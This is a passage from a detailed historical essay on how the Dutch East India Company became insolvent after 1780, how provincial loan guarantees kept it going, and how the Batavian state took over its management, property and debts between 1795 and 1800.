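The Exchange Bank took part on the same terms. In May 1782 the city of Amsterdam approved the exchange, and the bank lent another 2.5 million, about half of what the company already owed it. By the end of the year the company owed the bank 7.7 million.

Sources differ on who then carried this debt. Gaastra writes that the city took over the ƒ5.1 million from the bank to limit the damage, and that the debt was then exchanged for bonds along with the rest. In the ledgers that Quinn and Roberds studied, the debt stayed on the bank's books, and the city began moving the bonds off the books only in 1786, a few at a time. The city may have accepted responsibility for the debt in 1782 without removing it from the bank's accounts. The ledgers are better evidence of who was exposed to the loss in the following years.

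Holland's guarantee was weaker than it appeared. For three years from 1783, the company paid the bank neither interest nor principal. The exchange had removed the immediate danger that lenders would demand ƒ18 million, but the company now owed more than before and still could not pay the interest.

### A worked example

The example below shows how a shortage of cash can turn into insolvency. The normal year uses the company's own averages for the 1770s. For the war year, we assume that the company can sell only ƒ2 million of goods from its warehouses and cuts its spending to ƒ10 million.

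| ƒ million | Normal year | War year, lenders demand repayment | War year, with a moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction revenue | 20.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Spending in the Netherlands | 18.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Anticipation money to repay | 0 | 18.0 | 0 |
| Cash left over or missing | +1.3 | −26.0 | −8.0 |

In a normal year lenders renew the ƒ18 million, and the company has a little cash left. In a war year without a moratorium it is ƒ26 million short and has to stop paying. It is illiquid but far from insolvent, because it still owns ships, warehouses full of goods and a trading fund in Asia.

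The moratorium reduces the shortage to ƒ8 million. The company has to borrow that sum just to keep going, and the extra 50 per cent from its creditors would cover about one such year. Each further year then makes its balance sheet worse:

| ƒ million | Start | After two war years | After five war years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 74.0 | 70.0 | 64.0 |
| Debts | 25.6 | 41.6 | 65.6 |
| Net capital | 48.4 | 28.4 | −1.6 |

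Assets fall by ƒ2 million a year as the company sells its stock of goods, while debts rise by ƒ8 million. Net capital therefore shrinks by ƒ10 million a year, and the company becomes insolvent in the fifth year even if the British never capture a ship.

Captures make the company insolvent sooner. After two war years, the company in the example still has ƒ28.4 million more than it owes, but if it has also lost more than that in ships, cargoes and posts, it is already insolvent. It therefore matters a great deal whether a return fleet is waiting in Batavia or has been captured by the British. In either case its cargo can't be used to pay a lender in Amsterdam this year, but the company can still sell the goods in Batavia when peace comes.

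The example leaves out interest, dividends and any cash the company held at the start. It values stock at auction prices and assumes that the Asian posts break even. It also treats all spending as lost, although some of it actually went into ships and silver that the company still owned. The first three simplifications probably make the company look stronger than it was, and the last makes it look weaker.

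### Was the damage ƒ43 million?

De Vries and Van der Woude estimate the company's war damage at up to ƒ43 million. Whether that was enough to make the company insolvent depends on what the figure includes.

If ƒ43 million was the war's total cost to the company, including the running costs it had to borrow for, the company's assets probably still slightly exceeded its debts after the war. Its net capital in 1780 was ƒ62 million or ƒ48.4 million, depending on which debt figure is right, so ƒ19 million or ƒ5.4 million would have remained. It would have been insolvent, by about ƒ4 million, only under the lowest valuation of its Asian assets, which puts its 1780 net capital at about ƒ39 million.

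If the figure covers only lost property, the company's position was worse. Its assets would have fallen from ƒ74 million to ƒ31 million, against debts of ƒ38 million, leaving it insolvent by ƒ7 million at the end of the war.

The known captures fall far short of ƒ43 million. Saldanha Bay accounts for about 8 per cent of it. Nobody has a value for Nagapattinam or the vessels seized there, but they would have to be worth many times as much as Saldanha Bay to make up the rest. Two years of missing auctions could account for most of the ƒ43 million, since sales averaged ƒ20 million a year. But many of those goods were delayed rather than lost, and the company had not yet paid to ship them home. An estimate that counts them in full would overstate the lasting damage, so ƒ43 million is best treated as an upper limit.

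De Korte's debt figures are firmer evidence because they count what the company owed. Its debt rose from ƒ38 million at the end of the war to ƒ91 million in 1790, of which ƒ81 million was in arrears. The company had assets of ƒ74 million in 1780, so it could have been solvent in 1790 only if they had grown by more than ƒ17 million during the worst decade in its history. It therefore became insolvent sometime between the last part of the war and 1790, and the surviving estimates are too rough to narrow the date further.

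### The peace of 1784

The fighting ended with an armistice in January 1783, but the peace treaty did not come until May 1784. The Dutch had little to bargain with. Britain neglected the talks with the Dutch envoy, Brantsen, and broke them off for a time, according to *De patriottentijd. Deel 1*, a Dutch history of the period.

Two of the terms directly affected the company. Britain kept Nagapattinam, and the Dutch had to accept British navigation in the eastern seas. The company held on to most of its other posts.

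Nagapattinam lay on the Coromandel coast, where the company bought cloth, and the council on Ceylon had called the town a *voormuur*, or outer wall, for the island. Losing it made the cloth trade harder and left Ceylon more exposed.

The navigation clause made the company's spice monopoly much harder to defend, because British ships could now sail freely through the archipelago. Quinn and Roberds describe the clause as granting permanent free-trade access to the Dutch East Indies, and van Niekerk thinks it eventually ended many sources of Dutch colonial wealth.

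The company's losses began before the treaty. In every year from 1780 to 1795, including the four before the peace, it spent more on fitting out its ships than it earned from selling its goods. To repay ƒ38 million, it needed much larger profits than it had made before the war. At the average surplus of the 1770s, ƒ1.3 million a year, repayment would have taken 29 years even if the company paid no interest or dividends. The treaty made larger profits harder to earn by opening the company's most protected markets to its strongest competitor.

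## Why did an insolvent company survive for another fourteen years?

The company survived because the provinces of Holland and Zeeland guaranteed its new loans while its old creditors waited to be repaid. Each guarantee gave the provinces more to lose if the company failed, so they usually agreed to the next one. In return they demanded supervision and reform. They gained a good deal of control over the directors in the Netherlands but changed very little in Asia.

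### How it could still borrow

The moratorium of 1782 protected the company from its old lenders, but new ones wanted a state guarantee. Under the guarantee, the province of Holland had to repay them only if the company did not.

Holland gave or guaranteed three quarters of the company's loans in the years after 1780, according to Thomassen's *Inventaris van de archieven van de Hollandse Staatscommissies* (1985), a guide to the papers of the committees that supervised the company. Thomassen adds that there was no difference between the two in the end. In May 1782 Holland took all the company's goods and income as security.

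The old creditors could do little about this. Quinn and Roberds, following Steur, note that Dutch bankruptcy law made no provision for the failure of a body like the company. The provinces also kept extending the moratorium. In the winter of 1791–92 they extended it by another six months and let people who still held anticipation notes from before 1781 exchange them for guaranteed bonds, after a wait of about ten years.

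New lenders did better. Gaastra reports that after 1780 the company paid dividends only to shareholders who had subscribed to certain bond loans, which gave shareholders a reason to lend. When the company resumed some payments in 1786, the Exchange Bank made it three new short-term loans, and the company repaid them all. After the war it also bought or chartered private ships, and its own yards built replacements for those it had lost.

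The table lists the main public support the company received. Most of the entries come from Thomassen's guide. The figure for 1788 comes from *The Activities of S.C. Nederburgh as Commissioner-General (1791–1799)* (1985), a study of one of the company's last reformers.

| Date | Support |
|---|---|
| 1782 | Holland guarantees interest on the bonds that replace the anticipation money |
| December 1783 | Holland decides to borrow ƒ5 million for the company |
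| 1788 | Holland gives ƒ21 million in aid on the basis of a reform plan |
| July 1790 | Holland guarantees a ƒ10 million loan for its chambers; Zeeland has to guarantee a proportional loan for its own |
| 1791 | Holland guarantees a ƒ5 million loan to repay the one of 1783 |
| Late 1791 | Holland guarantees another ƒ6–7 million |
| Late 1792 | Holland and Zeeland guarantee a ƒ4 million loan, which fails |
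| First half of 1793 | Holland offers its chambers up to ƒ4 million and pays out ƒ500,000 |
| July 1793 | Holland guarantees ƒ4 million in bills of exchange |
| 1794 | The Holland chambers issue another ƒ3.5 million of these bills |

The 1791 loan of ƒ5 million brought in no new money, because all of it went to repay an earlier loan. The failed loan of 1792 was a worse sign, since the company could not raise ƒ4 million in the usual way even with the backing of two provinces.

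### From ƒ38 million to more than ƒ100 million

The company's debt rose from ƒ38 million at the end of the war to ƒ91.1 million by the end of the 1789–90 accounting year. That year's deficit was ƒ11.3 million.

The loans of 1783 and 1788 explain at most ƒ26 million of the ƒ53 million increase. Interest at 3 per cent on ƒ38 million would have added a little over ƒ1 million a year. Most of the rest was probably further borrowing to cover yearly deficits.

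The study of Nederburgh puts the company's remaining capital in Asia in 1790 at ƒ23.5 million, and its losses there at almost ƒ13 million. To cover its debts, the company would have needed another ƒ67.6 million of property outside Asia. Its ships and goods in the Netherlands had been worth only ƒ28 million before the war, so it was deeply insolvent by 1790.

Gaastra writes that the debt was well above ƒ100 million when the state took over management in March 1796. Based on the loans in the table, Holland guaranteed about ƒ24 million of new borrowing from July 1790 to the end of 1794, excluding the refinancing loan, the failed loan and the small cash advance. If investors took up all of this and the company repaid none of its older debt, it owed about ƒ115 million by then.

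Much of this money came from the same circles as before the war. The Exchange Bank held about a fifth of the debt in 1784. Gaastra finds that many of the Amsterdam Chamber's bondholders, including leading merchants, bankers and the company's own directors, also appear on its list of shareholders.

### Why the provinces paid

One clear motive was to protect earlier loans. Holland had taken the company's property as security, and that property was worth far more while the company kept sailing ships and holding auctions. In 1790 even the deputies of Utrecht, who opposed giving Holland and Zeeland control of the company, thought it fair to reassure the two provinces about the large sums they had advanced. But this motive explains the later guarantees better than the first guarantee, when Holland had much less at stake.

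The provinces also wanted Asian goods to keep arriving. According to the papers on a new loan in 1794, its purpose was to supply the Republic with return cargoes and keep the trade in Asia going. A printed memorandum of 1783 had already discussed the Republic's interest in that trade and in the company's existence. Gaastra estimates the company's trade at ƒ35 million around 1780, or 13 per cent of all Dutch foreign trade. The true share was larger, because merchants re-exported many of the goods to other European countries, and his figures count those sales as European trade.

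The evidence for a strategic motive is less direct. The supervising committee of the 1790s worked on the defence of the Asian posts as well as on the company's finances. In 1788 the Dutch and British governments agreed that each could send forces into the other's overseas territories to defend them against a European enemy. The government clearly cared who held the posts, but it may have guaranteed the loans for other reasons. The company also employed the soldiers and officials there, which probably mattered because the state would have had to pay them or give up the territory if the company had collapsed.

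Protecting jobs is another plausible motive. The company was the largest employer in the Republic, and Gaastra estimates that 1,000 to 1,300 men worked at its Amsterdam shipyards and main warehouse. The charter gave every chamber a fixed share of the work, so closing the company would have hurt all six chamber cities. But this motive is an inference from who stood to lose, not a reason taken from the provinces' resolutions.

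The same is true of the private interests of the governing families. These families certainly overlapped with the company's creditors, and some of their members helped to supervise it. Joachim Rendorp, a burgomaster of Amsterdam, sat on the committee that Holland and Zeeland set up in 1790. Gaastra documents that in 1782 the burgomasters tried to limit the damage to the city's bank. It is harder to establish whether they were also thinking of their private savings.

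Rivalry between the provinces helps explain why Zeeland kept paying. In 1788 it needed Holland's help to settle accounts between its chamber and the others, while Holland wanted Zeeland to contribute in proportion. They agreed that Holland would bear three quarters of future support and Zeeland one quarter, the same split of the business that the 1602 charter had set. Two years later Holland guaranteed its part of the ƒ10 million loan without consulting Zeeland's delegates, and Zeeland had to follow despite its protests.

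### New supervisors in the Netherlands

In June 1782, a month after taking the security, Holland sent its first committee to check how the company used its money. The committee also wanted to change the management, for instance by adding commissioners, most of whom Holland would appoint. The directors resisted government interference, and Zeeland feared that Holland would become even more dominant.

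National politics made agreement harder. The Patriots, who wanted to limit the stadtholder's power, controlled the States of Holland, while his supporters were stronger in the States General. The compromise of 1786 added six directors from Holland to the Amsterdam Chamber. They formed the Fifth Department, which was supposed to supervise the company and report to the States of Holland. The compromise passed the States General by the narrowest possible majority, and Zeeland at first refused to carry it out.

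The new department achieved almost nothing. After William V regained power in 1787, people came to see it as a way to take away his influence over the company. Holland and Zeeland agreed to reduce it to a body that prepared business for the Gentlemen Seventeen.

The State Committee of 1790 had more power. The directors had to consult it on every important matter and open all their papers to it. Holland supplied four of its six members. They soon began a broad review of the company and presented their main findings to the States of Holland in two secret reports, in January and on 14 July 1791.

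The reports covered the company's management in the Netherlands, how it traded, and its government overseas. Most of the proposals came from people who already knew the business well: Guill. Titsingh, a large shareholder, and three Amsterdam directors, Falck, Craeyvanger and Scholten. The committee also asked Holland to guarantee the company's borrowing "one more time". Holland did so, and gave further guarantees in each of the next three years.

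One set of reforms concerned the auctions. On 14 July Holland decided to appoint commissioners to run them. The company would now start with a high price and lower it until somebody bought, and it could sell leftover goods privately at any time. Merchants protested strongly. In 1792 the commissioners made a secret agreement with the trading house Cohen & Cie, which bought goods for a generous fee when bids fell below agreed minimum prices.

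The secrecy outlasted the old government. During the revolution of 1795, the keeper of the company's lodgings in The Hague hid the papers in a barrel of hay. The new committee that received them expected a public outcry and kept them secret too.

The Gentlemen Seventeen also gave up part of their monopoly in April 1791, when they approved a plan to leave the trade in cloth from Bengal and the Coromandel coast to private merchants. This was a break with the past, but decades of competition had already made the trade less profitable.

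Thomassen concludes that the reforms did not achieve what the reformers expected, partly because corrupt and incompetent managers at home and in Asia delayed them. Titsingh blamed the company's debts entirely on the war, an explanation that suited him because he wanted the company to continue. The war does fit the timing of the losses, but his explanation leaves out the thin margins and high dividends of the decades before it.

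### Two commissioners sent to Asia

The most ambitious reform was to send commissioners-general to Asia with authority over every post. On 23 May 1791, between the committee's two reports, William V and the Gentlemen Seventeen appointed Sebastiaan Cornelis Nederburgh, the company's chief advocate, and Simon Hendrik Frijkenius, a naval captain. They were to investigate abuses, reform the administration, and dismiss or prosecute corrupt employees of any rank. They could also sign treaties with Asian rulers.

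The company undermined the commissioners from the start by giving seats on the commission to Governor-General Willem Arnold Alting and his deputy, Hendrik van Stockum, who led the government it was supposed to investigate. It was an open secret that Alting and his family had enriched themselves illegally, according to Balk and van Dijk's *Inventaris van het archief van de commissarissen-generaal* (2003), a guide to the commission's papers.

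The mission was also slow. The two men left the Netherlands in December 1791 and reached the Cape in June 1792. They stayed for more than a year to settle a long dispute between the colonists and the company's officials, but only partly succeeded because they refused the colonists' demand to export their produce freely. They sailed on to Batavia in September 1793, which may be why some accounts date the mission to that year. They arrived in November, two and a half years after their appointment, and by then they were quarrelling with each other.

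Van Stockum had died in June. The remaining commissioners replaced him with Johannes Siberg, Alting's son-in-law, although their instructions did not allow it. William V had warned Nederburgh about Alting, but Nederburgh soon took Alting's side. That left Frijkenius as the only one of the four commissioners not on Alting's side. When Willem Jacob van de Graaff, the governor of Ceylon, came to take up the posts the directors had chosen for him, the majority refused to admit him. Early in 1796 they sent him back to the Netherlands, where the authorities cleared his name.

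Frijkenius kept trying to carry out his orders until he died in Batavia in June 1797. The commission dissolved in September 1799. It had introduced a tax on company offices and permitted private trade, but officials in Asia prevented the trade measure from having any effect. Corrupt employees avoided prosecution by paying to settle their cases.

Balk and van Dijk conclude that the commission came too late and lacked the strength to act. It was already weak before the war, having given Alting's family half of its seats more than a year before the French invaded the Netherlands. The invasion and the British occupation of many Asian posts then made its work harder. The provinces could threaten the directors with the loss of the next loan, but in Batavia the provinces depended on the cooperation of the officials they wanted to replace.

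In March 1795 Holland's newly appointed supervisors wrote to the Amsterdam Chamber: "If writing could have saved the company, how rich it would be!"

### What the loans did to the Exchange Bank

The Exchange Bank, often called the Bank of Amsterdam, paid for part of the rescue. Merchants used balances on its books to settle large debts across Europe. They normally valued this bank money 4½ to 5 per cent above ordinary coin, so a balance of 100 guilders bought about 105 guilders in coin. The premium depended on confidence in the bank.

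Before the war, that confidence was easy to justify. From 1775 to 1779, the bank held coin worth an average of 95 per cent of its customers' balances. Much of it came from merchants who had sold coin to the bank in exchange for balances and a receipt that let them buy the coin back within six months. During the war, they bought back most of this coin. Quinn and Roberds find that the amount held under this arrangement fell from 17 million bank guilders in March 1780 to 0.3 million in January 1783.

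At the same time the bank was lending more. By the end of 1782 the company owed it 7.7 million, well over a third of the bank's total assets of about 20 million. In the summer of 1783, coin covered only 28 per cent of balances.

The bank tried to support the premium by selling 3.5 million in coin during the first half of 1783. This helped for a while, but the bank could not keep selling when it had so little coin left and the company was paying it nothing.

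Quinn and Roberds calculate that by 1784 the bank was "policy insolvent". They mean that its debts exceeded its assets even after they counted its expected future income, so it could not keep its policies going without outside help. Their estimate of the shortfall depends on what the company's bonds were worth:

| Value of the company's bonds | Bank's shortfall in 1784 |
|---|---|
| The few prices known from auctions of company debt | About 2 million |
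| Nothing | Almost 10 million |

The first estimate doubled by 1789 as investors lost faith in the company. The difference between the two estimates for 1784 is close to the company's total debt to the bank. This suggests that the bank would still have had a problem, though a smaller one, if the company's debt had been sound. The city of Amsterdam was partly responsible, because it regularly took the bank's profits and borrowed from the bank without repaying. Still, the company's default made the bank's position far worse.

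Historians disagree about when the premium disappeared. Gaastra says that it was lost in 1789 and that a run then forced the bank to close for some time. In the monthly figures that Quinn and Roberds use, the premium was already down to about 3 per cent in early 1783, kept falling during the rest of the decade, and was below zero by November 1790. These figures are stronger evidence than a single date, so 1789 is probably about a year too early.

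The run may have happened in early 1791. The bank had first offered large customers silver at a price 9 to 10 per cent worse than the traditional rate, and nobody accepted. In January leading account holders protested to the city. The bank then let dealers withdraw coin at a small discount, and they took 344,000 guilders in two weeks. When it removed the discount, they took another 1.6 million in the next two weeks. The bank ended the offer in mid-February.

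The city then raised 6 million to rescue the bank. This would have been about enough, but only 40 per cent of it went to strengthening the bank's finances. The city took 28 per cent back in coin and used most of the rest to repay other loans. The company's bonds stayed on the bank's books. The premium recovered slightly, to just under 1 per cent, but the bank never regained its old position.

This decline also had other causes. The French Revolution unsettled the markets around 1790, and one observer at the time blamed large loans by Amsterdam bankers to foreign governments. But the bank's trouble had started years earlier, during the war, when it lent heavily to the company. About 2,000 account holders, most of whom had no say in that lending, bore part of the cost as their money lost value.

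### Control passed to the guarantors

In March 1790, Utrecht's deputies warned the States General that the guarantees would in effect make the company the property of Holland and Zeeland, answerable only to them. The deputies wanted to give the two provinces a right to information and nothing more.

The majority disagreed, and on 14 May 1790 the States General approved the State Committee. They added that they kept sovereignty over the company and that the committee would end once Holland and Zeeland had their money back. The company owed ƒ91 million and ran a yearly deficit, so nobody could expect repayment soon. The States General still issued the charter, but Holland decided whether the company had enough cash to operate under it.

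For decades the directors had borrowed privately and kept the government at a distance. They still ran the company from day to day and could delay reforms, but they now had to explain their decisions to outsiders and ask them for more money every year or so.

From the end of 1793, Holland limited its funding to what was needed to bring return cargoes to the auctions. By then Zeeland could no longer pay its agreed share, and its chamber's debts to the other chambers kept growing.

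In December 1791, Holland asked the State Committee what to do if the company could not survive without more guaranteed loans. The Gentlemen Seventeen discussed the same danger in secret in 1793. Holland's members of the committee then worked on plans to put the management under one central body before the company collapsed. They also looked for ways to save its trade and colonies afterwards, because these were the security for Holland's loans.

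## How did the Dutch state take over the company and its debts?

After a revolution removed the politicians who had protected the company's directors, the Dutch state dismissed the directors in December 1795 and put its own committee in charge in March 1796. Two years later, a new constitution transferred the company's property and debts to the nation. The company's last charter ended around the turn of 1800. The company had been insolvent for years by then, but its creditors initiated none of these steps.

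### The revolution of January 1795

In January 1795 a French army occupied the Dutch Republic. William V fled to England, and Dutch revolutionaries, many of them Patriots who had lost power in 1787, took over the towns and the provincial assemblies.

The directors lost their protectors at every level. The stadtholder was gone. New men replaced both the burgomasters who had helped choose the directors and the town delegates who had approved one loan guarantee after another. An assembly called the Provisional Representatives of the People of Holland replaced the States of Holland.

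The revolutionaries regarded the old elite as enemies. Under the constitution they adopted in 1798, the *Acte van staatsregeling*, every voter had to declare his unchanging aversion to the stadtholder's government, federalism and aristocracy. Known supporters of the stadtholder could not register to vote for at least ten years. Most of the company's directors owed their seats to that kind of government.

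The new rulers were also short of money. Postma (2017), in *Alexander Gogel (1765-1821)*, a biography of the republic's first head of finance, puts the public debt they inherited in 1795 at ƒ767 million. In the peace treaty of May 1795, they promised France ƒ100 million and agreed to maintain 25,000 French soldiers. Holland had been backing new loans to the company every year or so. With these other bills to pay, Holland's new government had good reason to want control over how the company spent the borrowed money.

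Although the company was already in debt in 1790, the old States General let the directors keep their posts and only put them under closer supervision. By 1795 the debt was larger, but the biggest change was that a new government now decided whether the directors stayed.

### From Holland's decrees to the decision of 24 December

Holland, the province that had guaranteed most of the company's loans, acted first. On 15 June 1795 the Provisionele Representanten van het volk van Holland issued the *Provisioneel decreet, op het werk der Oost-Indische Compagnie*, a provisional decree on the company's affairs. On 15 September they approved the *Decreet tot vernietiging van het tegenwoordige bewind der Oost-Indische Compagnie*, a decree to annul the company's "present management".

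The province of Holland replaced the company's managers but kept the company, which was the cautious choice. If the company had ceased to exist in September 1795, its creditors could have demanded payment from Holland immediately, because the province had promised to pay if the company did not. Under new managers, the company could continue to hold auctions and remain responsible for its own debts.

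Holland could not settle the matter alone, because the States General had granted the charter and a quarter of the business belonged to the Zeeland Chamber, which had its own directors. Zeeland had also resisted Holland's earlier attempts to take control. On 24 December 1795 the States General decided for the whole country, replacing the company's management with a single committee.

This was less than a year after the invasion. Under the old Republic, Holland had needed four years, from 1782 to 1786, just to add six directors to the Amsterdam Chamber.

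### The East India Committee

The new body was called the Committee for the Affairs of the East India Trade and Possessions. *Inventaris van de archieven van het Comité* (Colenbrander, 1899), a guide to its archive, describes four departments.

| Department | Members |
|---|---|
| Defence | 7 |
| Domestic government in the Indies and at the Cape | 7 |
| Trade and the fitting out of ships | 9 |
| Finance | 5 |
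| Total | 28 |

Other accounts give the committee only 21 members, but Colenbrander's total of 28 matches his provincial figures of 17 from Holland, 6 from Zeeland and 5 from the rest of the country. Perhaps the States General planned for 28 members and only 21 served.

On either count, the committee differed from the old board, the Gentlemen Seventeen, on which the chambers in Holland had held twelve or thirteen of the seventeen seats. In Colenbrander's list, Holland has 61 per cent of the committee's seats, and provinces that never had a chamber have five seats. The committee also had a permanent staff, including a receiver-general for its money and an inspector to supervise the bookkeepers.

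The members took their oath on 16 February 1796. Some of them held preparatory meetings in The Hague and Amsterdam later that month, and on 1 March the committee took over. The country's first National Assembly opened the same day, replacing the States General. The committee was completely subordinate to the Assembly, which had a colonial committee of its own. In 1798 the Executive (Uitvoerend Bewind), a government of five men, took over the Assembly's authority in these matters.

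The committee brought new people into the management. One member was Wiselius, a political ally of the finance head Gogel. According to Postma, Wiselius refused to take charge of the navy in 1798 but kept his seat on the committee. The committee's secretary, Theodorus van Kooten, left that year to run national education.

The war created much of the committee's work. As an ally of France, the Batavian Republic was fighting Britain again, and ships from Asia could not safely sail home. The committee appointed members to deal with return ships in Portugal and Norway, where the ships had probably taken shelter. For the time being it had no money to send out its own ships, so it chartered neutral Danish ones.

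By 1797 the committee had dismissed many employees in the Netherlands and moved most of the work to Amsterdam. This ended the fixed division of business among the chambers that the charter of 1602 had guaranteed. The other chamber cities protested, but they no longer had a say. Their chambers became local offices that kept accounts and made payments.

People with claims against the company now had to approach the committee. It received 871 petitions between March 1796 and May 1800, about four a week.

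### Articles 247 to 249

For its first two years the committee managed property that still belonged to the company, which had shareholders, debts and a charter. The constitution of 1798 changed this. On 22 January that year, supporters of a centralised state seized power in a coup. They cut the constitutional drafting committee from twenty-one members to seven, and it finished a draft in six weeks. On 23 April voters accepted the text by 153,913 to 11,597. The result is weak evidence of public opinion, because local committees had first purged the voters' assemblies, and nobody could vote on the company separately.

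Three articles of the *Acte van staatsregeling* settled the company's affairs.

| Article | Content |
|---|---|
| 247 | The Batavian Republic takes over all possessions and property of the "former" East India Company, together with all its debts. The charters once granted to the company are annulled. |
| 248 | The nation compensates the company's shareholders by buying them out. |
| 249 | The republic keeps, for the time being, all shipping of goods to the East Indies that it has not left to private merchants, and the shipping home of Asian produce, including tea from China. |

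Under Article 247, the republic nationalized the company and took on its debts, which far exceeded its assets.

The drafters probably took on the company's debts partly to protect the state's credit. In his comments on the draft's financial chapter, Gogel stressed that every state needed to maintain its credit, and he opposed any cut in the principal or interest of the public debt. The drafters used little of his advice but agreed with him on this point. His comments concerned the national debt in general, so they are only indirect evidence of why the drafters took on the company's debts. A practical reason was that much of this debt already carried a public guarantee, so the state would have had to pay it even if it had refused to take it over.

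Article 248 gave no price, date or method for the buyout. But the promise was hard to withdraw legally, because nobody could amend the constitution before 1804.

Article 249 was much easier to change, because an ordinary law could alter or repeal it. Under this article, the state replaced the company as monopolist. Merchants could keep the branches of trade already open to them, and the state carried on the rest under the terms of the last charter until parliament approved a new one. This temporary arrangement lasted for years. The historian van Rinsum notes that in November 1802 the government set up a commission to advise on how to conduct the trade and govern the possessions.

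### A government body without its own purse

The constitution also replaced the committee with a Council for the Asiatic Possessions and Establishments. Its rules seem designed to prevent what people had complained about under the old directors. The Executive could appoint and dismiss the council's nine members. They could not be close relatives of one another, take part in any trade, own land in the colonies or hold another office. Each received ƒ4,000 a year, the same as a member of parliament.

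Articles 241 and 242 required the Executive to ask parliament every year for the money to run the overseas possessions, to report what the council had received and spent, and to print the accounts. Any surplus went to the national treasury.

On paper, this ended self-financing. Unlike the company, the council needed parliament to approve its yearly budget, and it could not keep its earnings.

The accounts suggest that the new system worked roughly as intended. *Inventaris van de archieven betreffende de Comptabiliteit van de Oost-Indische Bezittingen, 1795-1813* (Colenbrander, 1901), a guide to the financial papers, lists yearly budgets from 1799 to 1808 and a register of payments for state subsidies from October 1801 to March 1808. But the old habits had not entirely disappeared. In 1803 the council made a secret decision about a loan.

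### Why historians usually give 1799 as the end

Sources give different dates for the company's end because the dates refer to different things. Van Rinsum puts the end in 1796 and most histories put it on 31 December 1799, though the constitution of April 1798 already used the phrase "former" company.

| Date | What ended | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| 24 December 1795 | The directors' right to manage the company, by decision of the States General | The directors' daily work, until the committee was ready |
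| 1 March 1796 | The directors' actual management | The company's charter, property, shares and debts |
| 23 April 1798 | The company's ownership of its property, its liability for its debts, and its charters | The committee, and trade under the committee's own charter |
| 31 December 1799 or 1 January 1800 | The last charter | The committee |
| 15 May 1800 | The committee, under a decree of 6 May | The council, and the work of settling old claims |

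The usual date depends on the charter, which the state had renewed repeatedly since 1602. The last renewal under the old Republic ran to the end of 1796. In October 1793 the States General raised the question of another extension, and in January 1794 the Gentlemen Seventeen asked the commissioners-general in Asia for their opinion. The commissioners finished their report on 4 July 1795. By then the old Republic's government had fallen, and Holland had issued its first decree on the company.

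The new government extended the charter to the end of 1798 and later extended it again. Article 247 annulled the company's old grants in 1798, but article 249 refers to the last charter "granted to the Committee", which helps to explain how a charter could remain in force. After the takeover, the committee held the charter in the company's place, and it continued to trade until that charter also ended.

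The Nationaal Archief guide has the state revoking the charter on 1 January 1800, but gives 31 December 1800 as the end of the final extension. Both dates may be correct, since the state could have cancelled the charter a year before it was due to expire. If so, *The East Indies* is wrong that the charter simply lapsed.

The most useful date for the transfer of power is 1796, when the directors lost control of the ships, money and appointments. For creditors and shareholders, 1798 mattered more. Little changed in practice at the end of 1799, although it is a convenient date.

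### How large was the debt?

Gaastra puts the company's debt in March 1796 at well over ƒ100 million. This is the most useful published total, although he does not break it down, and it fits the earlier estimate of about ƒ115 million. Interest at 3 per cent on ƒ115 million would have been about ƒ3.5 million a year, more than twice the company's average surplus in the 1770s.

The new managers wanted an exact figure for the company's debts. The financial papers include a list of the debts as of 29 February 1796, the last day before the committee took over, with the total divided among the chambers. The committee's finance department then examined the debts in 1796 and 1797.

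The papers also show that the company had several kinds of debt. It owed money on ordinary bonds, on bonds guaranteed by the States of Holland or the States General, and on anticipation money. It had raised other loans through lotteries in 1786 and 1790. Bills of exchange from Asia kept arriving for payment, and the company owed its employees wages. A total that covers only bonds and loans will therefore be lower than one that includes bills and wages.

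Another difficulty is that adding the company's debts to the public debt of ƒ767 million double-counts money that Holland borrowed and then lent to the company. Suppose Holland borrowed ƒ100 from an investor and lent it to the company. Holland then owed the investor ƒ100, and the company owed Holland ƒ100. When the nation took over both the company's debts and Holland's finances in 1798, it owed the second ƒ100 to itself, and only the investor still had to be paid.

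The company's debt was a heavy burden on the state, but even without this correction it was no more than about 15 per cent of the public debt. It was about as large as the payment promised to France.

### What happened to the bondholders

The constitution gave some of the company's creditors a stronger claim than others. Article 201 turned the debts and obligations of the former provinces into national ones. These included Holland's guarantees of company bonds, so the holder of a guaranteed bond had two claims on the nation, under articles 201 and 247. The holder of an old bond without a guarantee could rely only on article 247.

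Articles 202 and 203 required the state to exchange the old public bonds for new national ones within three years and ruled out any cut in principal or interest. Read strictly, both articles applied only to the debts of the central and provincial governments, not to the company's. But Article 241 included interest among the costs for which the Executive had to request money in the colonial budget, so the drafters may have expected the colonial administration to keep servicing the company's bonds.

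The state paid interest on company debt for at least a few years. Colenbrander lists records of interest coupons paid on both lottery loans up to 30 April 1801. The Hoorn office's records include entries for interest on guaranteed bonds in 1801 and 1802. There is also a file of company bonds that the administration cancelled in 1800.

The coupon records end in April 1801, which may indicate when the bonds entered the national debt. Voters had accepted the constitution in April 1798, so the three-year period for exchanging public bonds ended in the same month as the records. The administration may therefore have exchanged the lottery bonds along with the rest. The Hoorn entries suggest that it did not deal with every company bond at the same time, and the cancelled bonds of 1800 could have been exchanged, repaid or lost.

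The promise not to cut interest did not last. Napoleon annexed the country in July 1810 and reduced interest payments on the Dutch public debt to one third. The cut also applied to company bonds that had become part of that debt.

The state had taken over all the company's debts, including the ƒ15,000 in 3 per cent bonds held by the merchant in the earlier example. If it exchanged his bonds on equal terms, he was still entitled to ƒ450 a year in 1809 but received ƒ150 after the cut, or 1 per cent on his bonds.

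Holders of bills of exchange also had trouble getting their money. The council's offices compiled lists of unpaid bills from Asia between 1802 and 1804, and another list followed in July 1806. Between 1804 and 1806, holders of bills from the Cape made formal protests because nobody would accept or pay the bills. Many of these bills were probably new debts of the state's colonial government, not of the company. The state had promised to pay the company's creditors, but it was not a reliable payer.

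Employees were creditors too, and some of their claims took even longer to settle. Wage accounts of the company's former servants continue until 1825.

### Did the shareholders get their buyout?

Nobody knew what a fair price for the shares would be. The company's debts were far larger than its assets, so judged by its balance sheet the shares were worth nothing. Their total face value was ƒ6.44 million. Gaastra reports an average market price of 373 per cent of face value in 1777, which would have made all the shares worth about ƒ24 million before the war. A shareholder who had paid that price could regard even full repayment at face value as a loss of almost three quarters.

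The promise was unusual, since owners of an insolvent company normally receive nothing until its creditors have been paid in full. The drafters may have seen it as compensation for a right the state was taking away. Article 255 offered a similar buyout to people in the West Indian trade, but unlike the company's shareholders, they had to prove that the reorganisation there had harmed them.

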